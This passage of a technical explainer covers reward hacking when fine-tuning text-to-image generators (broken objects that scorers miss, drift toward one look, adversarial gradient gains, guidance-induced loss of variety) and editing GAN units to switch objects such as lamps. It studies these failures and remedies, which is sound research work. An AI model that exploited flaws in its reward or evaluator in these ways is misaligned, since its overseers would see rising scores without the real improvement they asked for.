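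He and colleagues explain this by applying the common target formula to two pictures that the original generator makes equally often. After steering, the first is exp((*R̃*<sub>1</sub> − *R̃*<sub>2</sub>)/β) times as likely as the second. If the proxy scores the worse picture one point higher, that picture becomes 2.7 times as common as the better one at β = 1 and 55 times as common under the stronger steering of β = 0.25. Stronger steering does no harm if the proxy ranks the pair correctly, so hacking requires pictures that the proxy ranks wrongly. There are many such pictures. Reward models learn from a limited set of human judgments and are reliable only on pictures similar to those judged. Rule-based scorers, such as a program that reads the text in a picture, check only one property.

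### Scorers overlook broken objects

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Janus-Pro, a generator that builds pictures token by token instead of removing noise, in separate runs with different rewards. One run used the Human Preference Score (HPS), a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between pictures. Another used Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects. A third used ORM, a language model with image input that judges whether the picture fits the prompt. A fourth combined HPS with Grounding DINO.

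Each single reward mostly improved the scores closest to itself. The detector and ORM runs got worse on preference and aesthetic scores. The HPS run got worse at showing the right objects, and its scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200 of about 3,000 scheduled steps. Its images also had garish colours, while the detector and ORM runs produced plain scenes centred on the requested objects. Images from every run, including the one with the combined reward, contained bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and merged bodies, such as a person with a bear's head.

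Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures to test whether the scorers detected such faults. The pictures in each pair shared a prompt, but human judges had marked one as intact and the other as containing artifacts.

| Scorer | Rated the intact picture higher | Tie | Rated the broken picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward, a preference model | 133 | 7 | 62 |
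| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward, the proposed remedy | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS performed at about chance level. The aesthetic scorer, a common training objective, gave the broken picture the higher score more often than chance would easily explain. The detector and ORM usually gave both pictures the same score. A tie doesn't penalise the distortion, so distortions can build up as a by-product of changes that raise the score.

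ArtifactReward fills this gap by asking a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability that the model answers "no". Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled pictures to search automatically for a better wording of the question, without training the model. They then measured the effect on WISE, a benchmark in which OpenAI's GPT-4o rates the pictures.

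| Janus-Pro model and rating | Before training | HPS | HPS and ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, realism | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 7 billion weights, realism | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 7 billion weights, aesthetics | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 7 billion weights, fit with the prompt | 0.434 | 0.416 | 0.426 |

On the larger model, HPS training made pictures prettier but less realistic than before, which fits the formal definition if realism is what counts. On the smaller model, the same training raised realism, so the broken rackets don't prove that the average picture got worse. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism well above the starting level on both models but lost part of the aesthetic gain, and it didn't fully restore how well the larger model's pictures matched their prompts. ArtifactReward also ranks about one pair in five wrongly, so longer training could exploit its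 mistakes too.

A more general remedy is to use several rewards at once, in the hope that images that exploit a flaw in one scorer will score worse on another. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, show the risk of using only one. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP's matching score alone. No change was visible after 100 steps, but after 400 the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while HPS had fallen by 2.8% and another preference model, HP, by 4.4%.

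Adding up the scores did not solve the problem, because training mostly raised HPS, the easiest one to raise. With equal weights on CLIP, HPS, HP and a fourth scorer called ICT, the trained model beat the original on HPS for 83% of pictures, but on each of the other three for between 47% and 52%.

Ba and colleagues blame the use of one global target for all prompts, when the highest achievable scores differ from prompt to prompt. They write the usual loss as a constant minus the weighted rewards. The constant has no effect on the gradient, so training keeps pushing scores up even when a prompt's images can't improve further without hacking. Their alternative gives each prompt its own stopping point. It generates 50 pictures per prompt and keeps the Pareto frontier, the pictures for which no other picture scores at least as high on every measure and higher on at least one. Training then moves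 the scores of new pictures toward those on the frontier. GPT-4o inspects samples at intervals, and when it finds early signs of hacking, the system drops the scorer responsible and returns to an earlier version of the model. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases.

With this method, 17.1% of pictures improved on all four scores, compared with 12.7% for the equally weighted sum, so most pictures still did not improve on at least one score. Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts. They preferred the new method's pictures to the original model's 76% of the time, to those from one of the weighted sums 80% of the time, and to those from training on HP alone only 61% of the time. HP had predicted 88% of human choices in an earlier test, compared with 60% for CLIP, so much of the benefit may come from having one good scorer.

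### Training drifts toward one look

A scorer may also rate some kinds of picture slightly higher regardless of the prompt. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, built a reward model from the internal features of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and trained it on about 800,000 human comparisons. They then used it to fine-tune the same generator with a faster variant of Flow-GRPO. To check for reward hacking, they tracked PickScore, a separate preference model not used in training.

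At first, PickScore and the training reward rose together. Later, PickScore stalled or fell, while the training reward levelled off or fluctuated. By step 780, people appeared in scenes whose prompts hadn't mentioned anyone, and prompts that didn't ask for a photograph often produced anime-style illustrations. Liu and colleagues attribute the extra people to the reward model, which tended to score pictures with people higher. They show example pictures but don't count how often either change occurred.

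The common target formula shows how a slight bias in the score can come to affect most pictures. Suppose that 1% of a generator's pictures contain an unrequested person, and that these pictures score 0.5 higher than the rest. At β = 0.1, steering multiplies their odds by *e*<sup>5</sup>, or about 148, and their share rises to 60%. Training also reinforces a general bias more often than a specific improvement, because the bias applies to every batch, while better bicycles are reinforced only by prompts about bicycles.

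The standard remedy is the KL penalty, which keeps the new generator close to the original. Liu and colleagues found that KL penalties, limits on the size of each update and continued training on ordinary pictures all delay hacking, but they don't say by how long. To measure the penalty's effect, He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 600 steps on a reward for rendering text correctly and, separately, for 2,000 steps on the GenEval reward for showing the right objects. They kept several scores out of training, including HPSv3, a newer preference model. They measured variety as the average distance between the features of pictures made for the same prompt.

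| Method | Text: accuracy | Text: HPSv3 | Text: variety | Objects: accuracy | Objects: HPSv3 | Objects: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

Without a penalty, both runs almost fully learned their task, but their images became worse and more alike. The KL penalty prevented most of this damage, but the model learned less in the same number of steps. This slowdown is larger when the desired behaviour is rare in the original model. In a counting task, accuracy after 2,000 steps was 0.77 without a penalty, 0.56 with a weak one and 0.41 with a stronger one.

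GARDO, He and colleagues' method, applies the penalty only to suspicious pictures. It ranks each picture against the rest of its batch under the training reward and two other scorers, the aesthetic score and ImageReward. If the training reward is text accuracy, and a picture beats 90% of the batch on it but only 20% and 30% on the other two, its suspicion value is 0.90 minus their average of 0.25, or 0.65. GARDO penalizes only the most suspicious tenth or so of the pictures, so the others can improve freely.

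GARDO also periodically replaces the penalty's reference model with a copy of the current model, which stops the penalty from growing until it blocks learning. When a picture scores above its group's average, GARDO multiplies the picture's advantage by its distance from the most similar picture in the group, so good pictures that look different count for more. On the object task, this weighting raised variety from 20.0 to 25.0.

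The results are good, but the design has two weak points. First, a broken picture gets no penalty if the training reward and both comparison scorers rate it highly, and one of those scorers, the aesthetic score, favoured the broken picture in most of Hong and colleagues' pairs. Second, replacing the reference removes any fixed limit on how far the model can move from the original. The measurements fit these concerns. On the object task, HPSv3 stayed below its starting value. When text training continued to 1,400 steps, accuracy rose to 0.96, but HPSv3 fell to 9.51 and variety to 21.0.

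He and colleagues also found a smaller cause, which is that Flow-GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of scores in the group. Four pictures that score 0.801, 0.800, 0.800 and 0.800 therefore get the same advantages as four that score 1, 0, 0 and 0, even though the 0.001 difference may be noise. Removing the division raised HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32 in the text run without a penalty, and from 6.73 to 6.91 in the object run. The KL run in the table also omits the division.

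Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, look for the cause in the timing of the reward. DDPO and similar methods give every denoising step the same final score, even though early steps work on near-noise and late steps only adjust details. Yan and colleagues therefore change the reward as the picture forms:

- In the early steps, the reward grows with the distance between the current state and the starting noise, so training favours getting out of the noise quickly.
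- In the middle steps, it is the ordinary score plus a bonus for changing the estimated finished picture. The bonus becomes a penalty when the change weakens the match with the prompt.
- In the late steps, it falls with the squared distance from the picture that the original model would have made, and the ordinary score no longer counts.

The switching points are not fixed in advance. They depend on how the signal-to-noise ratio and CLIP's matching score change from step to step.

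To compare methods fairly, Yan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each one until its aesthetic score had risen from 5.5 to about 6, since a method that optimizes less would otherwise look safer than it is. On a measure of how varied the pictures look, the original model scored 0.646, DDPO 0.601 and the staged rewards 0.653. Another recent method, B2DiffusionRL, preserved variety almost as well as the staged rewards, at 0.647. ImageReward fell slightly under DDPO, from 0.92 to 0.90, and rose to 1.00 under the staged rewards. In a separate test with PickScore as the reward, adding the late-stage reward to the other two raised CLIP's matching score slightly, from 0.241 to 0.244. Some decline still appeared late in training, once the aesthetic score went above about 7.

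### Gradients can raise a score without a visible change

Optimizing a picture's pixels directly can fail in a stranger way, with the score rising sharply while a person sees no difference, or sees only noise. This happens because CLIP's picture network reduces 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each) to 512. Around any picture there are therefore at least 150,016 independent directions in which a very small change leaves CLIP's output the same, so a score based on that output captures little of what is in the picture.

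Small changes in the other directions add up. Suppose the score has a slope of 0.001 for each colour value, upward for some and downward for others. Moving all 150,528 values by 0.01, each in the direction that increases the score, raises it by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 in one of them is hard to see. Pictures altered this way are called adversarial examples, and they are why Ho and Salimans distrusted gains from classifier guidance.

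Yet the same gradients can carry a great deal of visible structure. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, used CLIP to make pictures without any trained generator. When they adjusted the pixels directly to match a caption, they got noise-like patterns. They then built the picture from layers of different sizes, from a single coloured square to a full 224 × 224 grid, and optimized all the layers together:

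*I* = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ<sub>r</sub> resize(*P*<sub>r</sub>))

Here *P*<sub>r</sub> is the layer with *r* × *r* pixels, "resize" stretches it to full size, and tanh keeps the colours within the valid range. At each step, they also scored 32 copies of the picture, each randomly shifted by up to 56 pixels and with noise added, and averaged the gradients of three CLIP models. After 100 steps they had a recognizable picture, such as an erupting volcano or a street in Cambridge on a winter night.

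The layers work because a coarse square receives the sum of the gradients of all the pixels it covers. If four neighbouring pixels have gradients of 1, −1, 1 and −1, the sum is 0 and the coarse square doesn't change. If all four have a gradient of 0.2, the sum is 0.8. This shifts influence from fine patterns of alternating sign, which are typical of adversarial noise, to broad shapes. Random shifts have a similar effect because a pattern has to raise the score wherever it lands.

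Fort and Whitaker compared three versions of the method on one example. Optimizing the pixels directly produced noise. Using altered copies of the image and several CLIP models produced some structure, and adding the layers produced a coherent picture. That picture also had the balance of coarse and fine detail found in natural photographs, with power falling roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency. The evidence is mainly a set of chosen pictures, without human ratings or a success rate, and some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. One form of hacking remained, because CLIP's score also rises when the caption's words appear in the picture. To prevent this, Fort and Whitaker added the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" as a target with a negative weight.

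A trained generator restricts the search much as the layers do. Before the current systems, artists optimized the latent codes of GANs for CLIP's score and soon found that they also needed altered copies. Fine-tuning loosens the restriction because it changes which pictures the generator can make. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 hypothesis by Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues that methods like DRaFT are easier to hack than policy gradients because they follow the scorer's gradient directly. This is plausible because a policy gradient can reinforce only tricks that appear in sampled pictures. But policy gradients still produced noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds in He and colleagues' runs.

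According to Fort and Whitaker, defences against adversarial pictures have improved robustness on small datasets, but none has worked at scale. Checking images with a second scorer may also fail, because some adversarial pictures fool more than one model. Fort and Whitaker cite attacks from 2024 that fooled GPT-4, Claude and Gemini.

### Strong guidance makes pictures more alike

Classifier-free guidance needs no outside scorer, so its failure has a different source. Part of the loss of variety is intended. At scale *s*, the stated target is

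*p*(*x* | *c*)<sup>*s*</sup> · *p*(*x*)<sup>1−*s*</sup>

which favours pictures that are much more probable with the prompt than without it. Ho and Salimans acknowledged that anyone who uses guidance has to decide whether the lost variety is acceptable. But the sampler doesn't draw from this target, and the pictures can be even more alike than the formula implies.

The mismatch arises because guidance adds noise to each of the two distributions and then combines them. A correct sampler would combine them first and then add noise, which gives a different result. *What does guidance do?* (2024) credits Bradley and Nakkiran with a simple Gaussian example. Each picture is a single number with mean 0, and its variance is 2 without the prompt and 1 with it. Multiplying powers of Gaussians adds their precisions (1 divided by the variance), weighted by those powers. The target therefore has precision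 *s*/1 − (*s* − 1)/2 = (*s* + 1)/2, and variance 2/(*s* + 1).

The sampler, however, follows the gradient of the log-probability at each noise level. For a Gaussian with variance *V*, that gradient is −*x*/*V*. Adding noise of variance *n* turns the two variances into 1 + *n* and 2 + *n*, so guidance uses

−*x* · [*s*/(1 + *n*) − (*s* − 1)/(2 + *n*)]

At *s* = 3 and *n* = 1, the guided gradient is −0.83*x*. The correct target has variance 0.5, or 1.5 after noise is added, so its gradient is only −0.67*x*. Guidance pulls too hard toward the centre at every noise level, and the errors accumulate. If the sampler starts from very strong noise and adds no more during sampling, the final variance is 2<sup>1−*s*</sup>.

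| Guidance scale | Variance of the stated target | Variance of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7.5 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

At a scale of 7.5, which Clark and colleagues used, the samples have less than a twentieth of the target's variance. Real image distributions are far more complicated, so this example shows that the bias exists and which way it goes in this case, but not how large it is in practice.

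Samplers that add noise at every step are also biased. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) summarizes Bradley and Nakkiran's finding that the two kinds of sampler produce different distributions, neither of which is the stated target. In the limit of small steps, the noisy sampler alternates between an ordinary denoising step for the prompt and a random correction toward the sharpened distribution at the current noise level.

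Other work has studied distributions with more than one cluster. *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (2024) uses mixtures of Gaussians to explain why guidance makes a classifier more confident and the samples less diverse. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram and colleagues) studies one-dimensional distributions with two clusters. According to *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025), it found that strong guidance pushes samples to the edge of the prompted distribution. There, even a small error in the network's estimates can carry a sample outside the range of real data. This may partly explain why very high guidance scales produce odd images as well as repetitive ones.

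According to *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025), nearly all theory of guidance assumes that the pictures for a given prompt form a single cluster. But real prompts allow several quite different kinds of picture. A bedroom may be modern or Victorian, and a theory that assumes one cluster can't explain why guidance would drop one of the two.

*Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) derives the term missing from the usual formula. This term is the gradient of a Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and it pushes samples apart. In the Gaussian example at *s* = 3 and *n* = 1, it equals 0.17*x*, the difference between −0.67*x* and −0.83*x*, so it points away from the centre. The term is hard to compute, but it vanishes as the noise approaches zero.

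The proposed remedy starts with a picture made without extra guidance, then repeatedly adds some noise and removes it again with guidance. The first picture supplies the variety, and the later passes improve quality at noise levels where the missing term matters less. The paper reports that this keeps the original model's variety while making better pictures. The extra passes take more computing, and the samples follow the target only approximately. Lowering the guidance scale also keeps variety and takes less computing, but the pictures match the prompt less closely.

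### Some wishes are hard to score

A better optimizer does not solve the problem of an objective that nobody knows how to write down. He and colleagues contrast pictures with mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check whether an answer is right. Some picture requests come close to this, such as "five apples" or a sign with a given spelling, but the check covers only part of what the user wants. When He and colleagues asked for a storefront with "GARDO" written on it, a generator trained without safeguards and rewarded only for accurate, readable text produced noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds.

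The unlit bedroom has the same difficulty. The objective needs a lamp detector plus scorers for the furniture, the glow on the wall and the remaining light. Each scorer has its own errors, and someone has to decide how to weigh a moved chair against a faint glow.

Reward models trained on human choices remove the need to spell out what people want, but they predict those choices only moderately well. Liu and colleagues compared ten of them, and the best, HPSv3, agreed with people on 75% of image pairs, averaged over four test sets. A perfect score isn't possible, because people disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves. Their choices also combine separate preferences. Liu and colleagues noticed that their own reward model tended to favour an attractive picture with a small mistake over a plainer one that followed the prompt exactly. They recommend adding a scorer for how well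 the image matches the prompt, but then someone again has to choose how much weight each score gets.

The evidence on reward hacking has the same problem. PickScore, HPSv3 and GPT-4o's ratings are also proxies, and they reveal hacking only when they disagree with the training reward. A fault that all of them miss, as many scorers missed the broken tennis rackets, would look like progress. Human comparisons are a more direct test, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers typically run them on a few hundred prompts after training, while the optimizer uses its scorer on every image it generates.

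## How can the parts of a generator that draw an object be found and switched?

To control a generator by changing its internal parts, someone must first find the few numbers, among thousands, that make a lamp appear or glow. Training does not label these numbers.

Bau and colleagues developed GAN Dissection, a systematic method for finding the parts of a GAN that draw an object. They studied Progressive GANs, each of which generates one kind of scene, such as bedrooms, conference rooms or churches. The method first finds units that are active where an object appears in the picture. It then forces those units off and on to test whether they draw the object.

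### Matching units to objects

Unit 65 in the third layer of a dining-room generator is a good example. Dissection compares its grid of activations with the finished picture in four steps:

1. Enlarge the grid to the size of the picture.
2. Mark every pixel where the enlarged grid exceeds a threshold.
3. Use a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a kind of object, to mark the pixels that show a table.
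4. Measure how well the two sets of marked pixels overlap across many pictures.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU<sub>u,c</sub> = E<sub>z</sub> |(*r*<sub>u</sub><sup>↑</sup> > *t*<sub>u,c</sub>) ∧ *s*<sub>c</sub>(*x*)| / E<sub>z</sub> |(*r*<sub>u</sub><sup>↑</sup> > *t*<sub>u,c</sub>) ∨ *s*<sub>c</sub>(*x*)|

Here *r*<sub>u</sub><sup>↑</sup> is the enlarged grid of unit *u*, *t*<sub>u,c</sub> is the threshold, and *s*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) marks the pixels of picture *x* that show object *c*. ∧ keeps pixels in both sets, ∨ keeps pixels in at least one, the bars count pixels, and E<sub>z</sub> averages over random latent codes. Suppose that, on average, the unit marks 300 pixels per picture, tables cover 200, and 100 pixels are in both sets. The union is then 400 pixels and the IoU is 0.25, compared with 1 for a perfect match.

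A very low threshold would mark almost the whole picture, and a very high one would mark almost nothing. The method therefore uses a separate set of pictures to choose the threshold at which the unit's marks carry the most information about the object's marks, measured as their mutual information divided by their joint entropy.

Unit 65 matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, even though the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. It was one of 31 units in its 512-unit layer that matched tables or parts of tables. In a living-room generator, 65 units of one layer matched sofas. Some units are more specific, such as the separate ones for a person's head and body in the conference-room generator. But Bau and colleagues set a low threshold for counting a unit as a match. They required an IoU above 0.05 and marks that were right for more than 75% of pixels.

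Most of the units that match objects are in the middle of the network. In a living-room generator with 14 convolutional layers, the first layer had almost none, layers 4 to 7 had many, and units from layer 10 onward mostly matched materials, edges and colours. An engineer who wants to remove a lamp would therefore look in the middle layers, where the generator has separated the objects but not yet drawn their texture.

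Human labels suggest that people can interpret only part of a layer. Annotators looked at the pictures that most strongly activated each of a layer's 512 units and described the highlighted parts in a word or two. For 201 units, at least half of the labels agreed. The other 311, well over half of the layer, had no such agreed description. Dissection gave confident labels to 154 of the 201 units, and raters judged 149 of those labels accurate.

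The segmentation network limits what dissection can find. One unit consistently responded to white stripes at the top and bottom of pictures, but the network had no label for them. The network can also mislabel distorted pictures. In an older GAN trained on bedrooms, units were falsely matched to sky, ground and buildings. Most of these matches disappeared when Bau and colleagues excluded units that were most active in unrealistic pictures. Controlling a generator through its internal parts still depends on an evaluator in this method, but the evaluator only has to recognize objects, not judge whether a picture is good.

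### Forcing units off and on

A unit that is active where an object appears does not necessarily draw that object. A unit that helps to draw bedside tables would be active near most lamps, but switching it off might not remove the lamps. Later layers might also not use a unit, even if its activity closely matches the position of lamps. And if dozens of units match the same object, switching off one may change little because the rest still carry the information.

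The second stage therefore changes the units and looks at the result. Ablating a group of units *U* gives the picture *x*<sub>a</sub> = *f*(0, *r*<sub>rest</sub>). Insertion sets them to high values *k* and gives *x*<sub>i</sub> = *f*(*k*, *r*<sub>rest</sub>). Each value in *k* is the unit's average activation at places where the object normally appears. The average causal effect of the group on object *c* is

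δ<sub>U→c</sub> = E<sub>z,P</sub>[*s*<sub>c</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>)] − E<sub>z,P</sub>[*s*<sub>c</sub>(*x*<sub>a</sub>)]

where the average covers random codes *z* and locations *P* in the picture. Suppose lamps cover 3% of pixels after insertion and 0.5% after ablation, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. To compare rare objects with common ones, Bau and colleagues divide by the object's usual share. If lamps usually cover 2% of pixels, the effect is 1.25.

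Objects tend to depend on several units, and there are more than 10<sup>35</sup> ways to choose 20 units out of 512. Bau and colleagues made the search manageable by allowing units to be partly switched. Each unit gets a number α<sub>u</sub> between 0, which leaves it alone, and 1, which switches it completely. The search starts with α<sub>u</sub> proportional to the unit's IoU. It then follows the gradient to raise the causal effect, with a penalty on large values of α that favours a small group. The generator's weights stay fixed throughout. The 20 units with the highest α values are selected.

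### What twenty units can remove or add

In a conference-room generator, Bau and colleagues found a separate group of 20 units for each of five objects and switched off each group in 1,000 pictures. People, curtains and windows mostly disappeared. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely vanished.

Their explanation is that a generator can leave out an object only if its presence varied in the training pictures. Some conference rooms contain people, but nearly all have chairs. The results for windows support this idea, because windows were easy to remove from conference rooms. Removing them from bedrooms was as hard as removing tables and chairs from conference rooms. In some kinds of scene, ablation replaced windows with similar-looking objects such as paintings. Another possible explanation is that 20 units are too few for some objects, since 31 units matched tables in the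 dining-room generator. The published comparison fixes the number at 20, so it can't rule this out.

Removing an object also leaves an area that must be filled. The generator's later layers fill it using the remaining activations, so no manual painting is needed. In a church scene from lecture slides by Bau (2020), first author of GAN Dissection, buildings become visible after the tree units are switched off.

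Because the activations form a grid, an engineer can also switch units in just one part of the picture. GAN Paint, a drawing program presented on the project page by Bau and colleagues, works this way. Each button, such as "door" or "brick", stands for a group of 20 units, which the user switches on or off by painting over part of the picture.

Whether an object can be inserted depends on the surroundings. When Bau and colleagues switched on the door units at one location in a church scene, the new door's size, angle and style suited the building. Doors appeared most readily where there was already a window or brickwork, and the same change produced no door in the sky or on a tree. Tracing the change through the network showed that it affected the last layers less in those places than on a building, but didn't show which calculation suppressed it. Switching activations can't remove this restriction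 because it comes from how the later layers respond. Bau (2020) describes a follow-up project that edits such rules in the weights.

### Switching off the units that cause flaws

The same technique can repair bad pictures. For each of the 512 units in one layer, Bau and colleagues displayed the ten pictures, out of 1,000, that activated it most strongly. A person then marked the units whose pictures had visible flaws, and found 20 of these artifact units in about ten minutes.

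Ablating them removed the flaws and left the rest of the pictures unchanged. Bau and colleagues measured the improvement with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures as an image-recognition network represents them. A lower FID is better because it means the two sets of statistics are closer.

| Change to the generator | FID | Raters who found the changed picture more realistic than the original |
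|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 artifact units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

Switching off 20 random units did not help, so the gain came from choosing the right units. However, the FID figures come from 10,000 pictures in which the artifact units were strongly active, so they measure how well the repair works on pictures that need it, not how much it improves the generator's average output.

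A program can do part of the search. Bau and colleagues generated 200,000 pictures. For each unit, they took the 10,000 pictures that activated it most and calculated their FID. Half of the 20 units with the worst scores were also among the 20 that a person had marked. Ablating the 20 worst-scoring units also improved pictures, so FID can partly replace human judgment. Bau's slides show the same idea applied to watermarks in generated pictures, by setting 30 units in another layer to zero.

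This kind of repair can only remove flaws caused by a small group of units. A search that examines units one at a time would miss a flaw that arises from many units acting together.

### One channel for one attribute

A group of 20 units gives only coarse control over a property such as brightness or hair colour. StyleGAN2 offers finer control because of how it uses the latent code. A small network turns the code *z* into a vector *w* of 512 numbers. Each layer converts *w* into its own style values, one for each channel. A style value scales the weights that the layer applies to that channel, much like a volume control.

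Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, studied the set of all these values, which they call StyleSpace. A StyleGAN2 model that generates 1,024 × 1,024 pixel images of faces has 9,088 of these values. Of these, 3,040 affect only how the network converts its channels into colours, and none of those acts on a particular object. The other 6,048 shape the picture's content.

Changing one entry of *w* alters the style values in every layer, while changing one style value alters a single channel. To test whether this makes StyleSpace easier to control, Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and used classifiers to label attributes such as smiling or grey hair. They scored each set of numbers on three measures. Disentanglement is high when each number relates to at most one attribute, completeness is high when each attribute relates to at most one number, and informativeness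 is high when the numbers predict the attributes accurately.

| Numbers examined | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code *z* | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Intermediate vector *w* | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Style values | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The vector *w* contains nearly all the information about these attributes, but the style values separate the attributes much better. These scores measure only association, so Wu and colleagues also changed individual values and looked at the resulting pictures.

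Useful channels were found in two ways. The first needs no examples of the desired change. It uses gradients to map where in the picture each channel has the strongest effect, then compares this map with a segmentation of the picture, much as GAN Dissection does. A channel counts as local if its strongest overlap is with the same region in most of 1,000 pictures. In the face model, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels were local (31%). In a bedroom model, 421 of 5,376 were (8%), and the largest share of those acted on the bed. Faces in the training set are carefully aligned and bedrooms vary far more, which may explain the difference.

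Local channels can be very specific. Four channels for the ear region separately control whether the ear is visible, its shape and whether it has an earring. Of the ten most local channels for each part of the face, Wu and colleagues judged that between four and ten had a meaningful effect.

The second way starts from pictures that show the desired attribute. For each channel *u*, Wu and colleagues express its value in each example as a number of standard deviations from its average over all generated pictures. They then rank channels by

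θ<sub>u</sub> = |μ<sub>u</sub>| / σ<sub>u</sub>

where μ<sub>u</sub> is the average of these deviations over the examples and σ<sub>u</sub> is their spread. If one channel is consistently high in pictures of grey-haired people, with an average deviation of 3 and a spread of 0.5, its score is 6. A channel with an average of 1 and a spread of 2 scores only 0.5, because it varies too much among the examples to explain what they share.

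Using 1,000 examples per attribute, Wu and colleagues found at least one channel that controlled the attribute by itself for 16 of 26 face attributes. The top-ranked channel did this for 14 of the 16. The other ten attributes, which included "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones", had no such channel. Each of them combines several visible changes, so a single channel may not be enough to control it.

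Far fewer examples are often enough. In tests on sideburns, smiles and grey hair, 20 examples put a correct channel among the top five more than 92% of the time when the search was limited to channels active in the relevant part of the face. InterFaceGAN, an earlier method that uses labelled pictures to find directions in *w*, needs about 10,000 pictures with the attribute and 10,000 without it.

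### Finding directions without labels

*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) finds controls without labels or examples. For StyleGAN models, it samples a million random vectors *w* and applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. This took about two minutes. Moving along one of these directions changes the picture, and a person then names the change.

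The largest directions control broad features such as viewpoint and head rotation, and later ones control details. Many directions change several things at once. In the face model, the second direction turns the head but also changes the apparent gender. Applying it only to the first three layers turns the head with almost no other change. Another direction changes age, hairstyle and lighting, and applying it only to later layers changes the lighting more cleanly.

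However, a user can't ask for a particular change and has to try directions until a useful one turns up. Many directions still change several things at once, and some work only on certain pictures. For example, a "beard" direction affected only male faces and a "lipstick" direction only female ones, which Härkönen and colleagues attribute to biases in the training pictures.

Wu and colleagues compared the side effects of StyleSpace, GANSpace and InterFaceGAN when editing gender, grey hair and lipstick. They used each method to shift the output of a classifier for the target attribute by the same amount, then measured how far the outputs of classifiers for other attributes moved. Editing single StyleSpace channels had the smallest average side effects for all three attributes at every strength tested. InterFaceGAN sometimes changed who the person appeared to be, and GANSpace aged the face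 when it turned the hair grey. The comparison covers only three attributes of faces, and classifiers can miss changes they were not trained to detect. Still, this is the right kind of test, because it compares side effects between edits that change the target attribute equally.

### The unlit lamp

Sam Marks's post *turning off lights with model editing*, published in May 2023, recounts the anecdote Bau tells in talks about the unlit bedroom. Prompts had failed, apparently because captions of such pictures seldom mention the lamps. Bau's group then turned to a GAN that generates bedrooms, found a neuron that controlled the brightness of the lamps, and set it to the level they wanted.

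Marks tried three prompts on DALL-E 2, including "a bedroom with unlit lamps". He got one borderline success, in which the whole room was dark. In a comment under the post, he says that the story about prompts does not come from the paper he links to, *Local Relighting of Real Scenes*. That paper uses a GAN with no text input and doesn't discuss prompts.

The evidence about prompting therefore comes from a second-hand account and three attempts. The comparison is also uneven, because DALL-E 2 had to handle any request, while the GAN could only make bedrooms and gave direct access to its activations. A fair test would apply both kinds of control to the same generator. Marks also notes that, as far as he knows, nobody tried fine-tuning, which he expects would have worked.

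The paper itself gives good evidence that the channel exists. Cui and colleagues generated 12 bedrooms with StyleGAN2 and chose one in which a lamp cast light on a wall. They marked the lit area of the wall, not the lamp, because they wanted a channel that changes how light spreads through the room. Then they set each of 5,120 channels to zero in turn, generated the picture again, and added up how much the pixels changed inside the marked area *T*:

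score of a channel = Σ |*x* − *x*′| ∘ *T*

where *x* is the original picture, *x*′ is the changed one, and ∘ *T* discards everything outside the marked area. The channel with the highest score became the lamp control.

One annotated picture was enough, whereas Wu and colleagues typically used 10 to 30 examples. The search measures each channel's causal effect directly by changing the channel and observing the result. But it counts every change in the marked area, so a channel that repainted the wall could also score well. The five highest-ranking channels controlled somewhat different things, including reflections, the size of the lampshade, and the colour and angle of the light. Cui and colleagues looked at their effects and found that the top-ranked channel suited their purpose best. The search also found a channel for the light coming through windows.

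The channel was better at brightening lamps than at turning them off. Positive settings made them glow realistically, but negative settings often put an unnatural dark patch over the lamp. This may be because the generator was trained on pictures of rooms in which lamps are usually lit, so pushing the channel far below its normal range gives the later layers values they rarely received in training.

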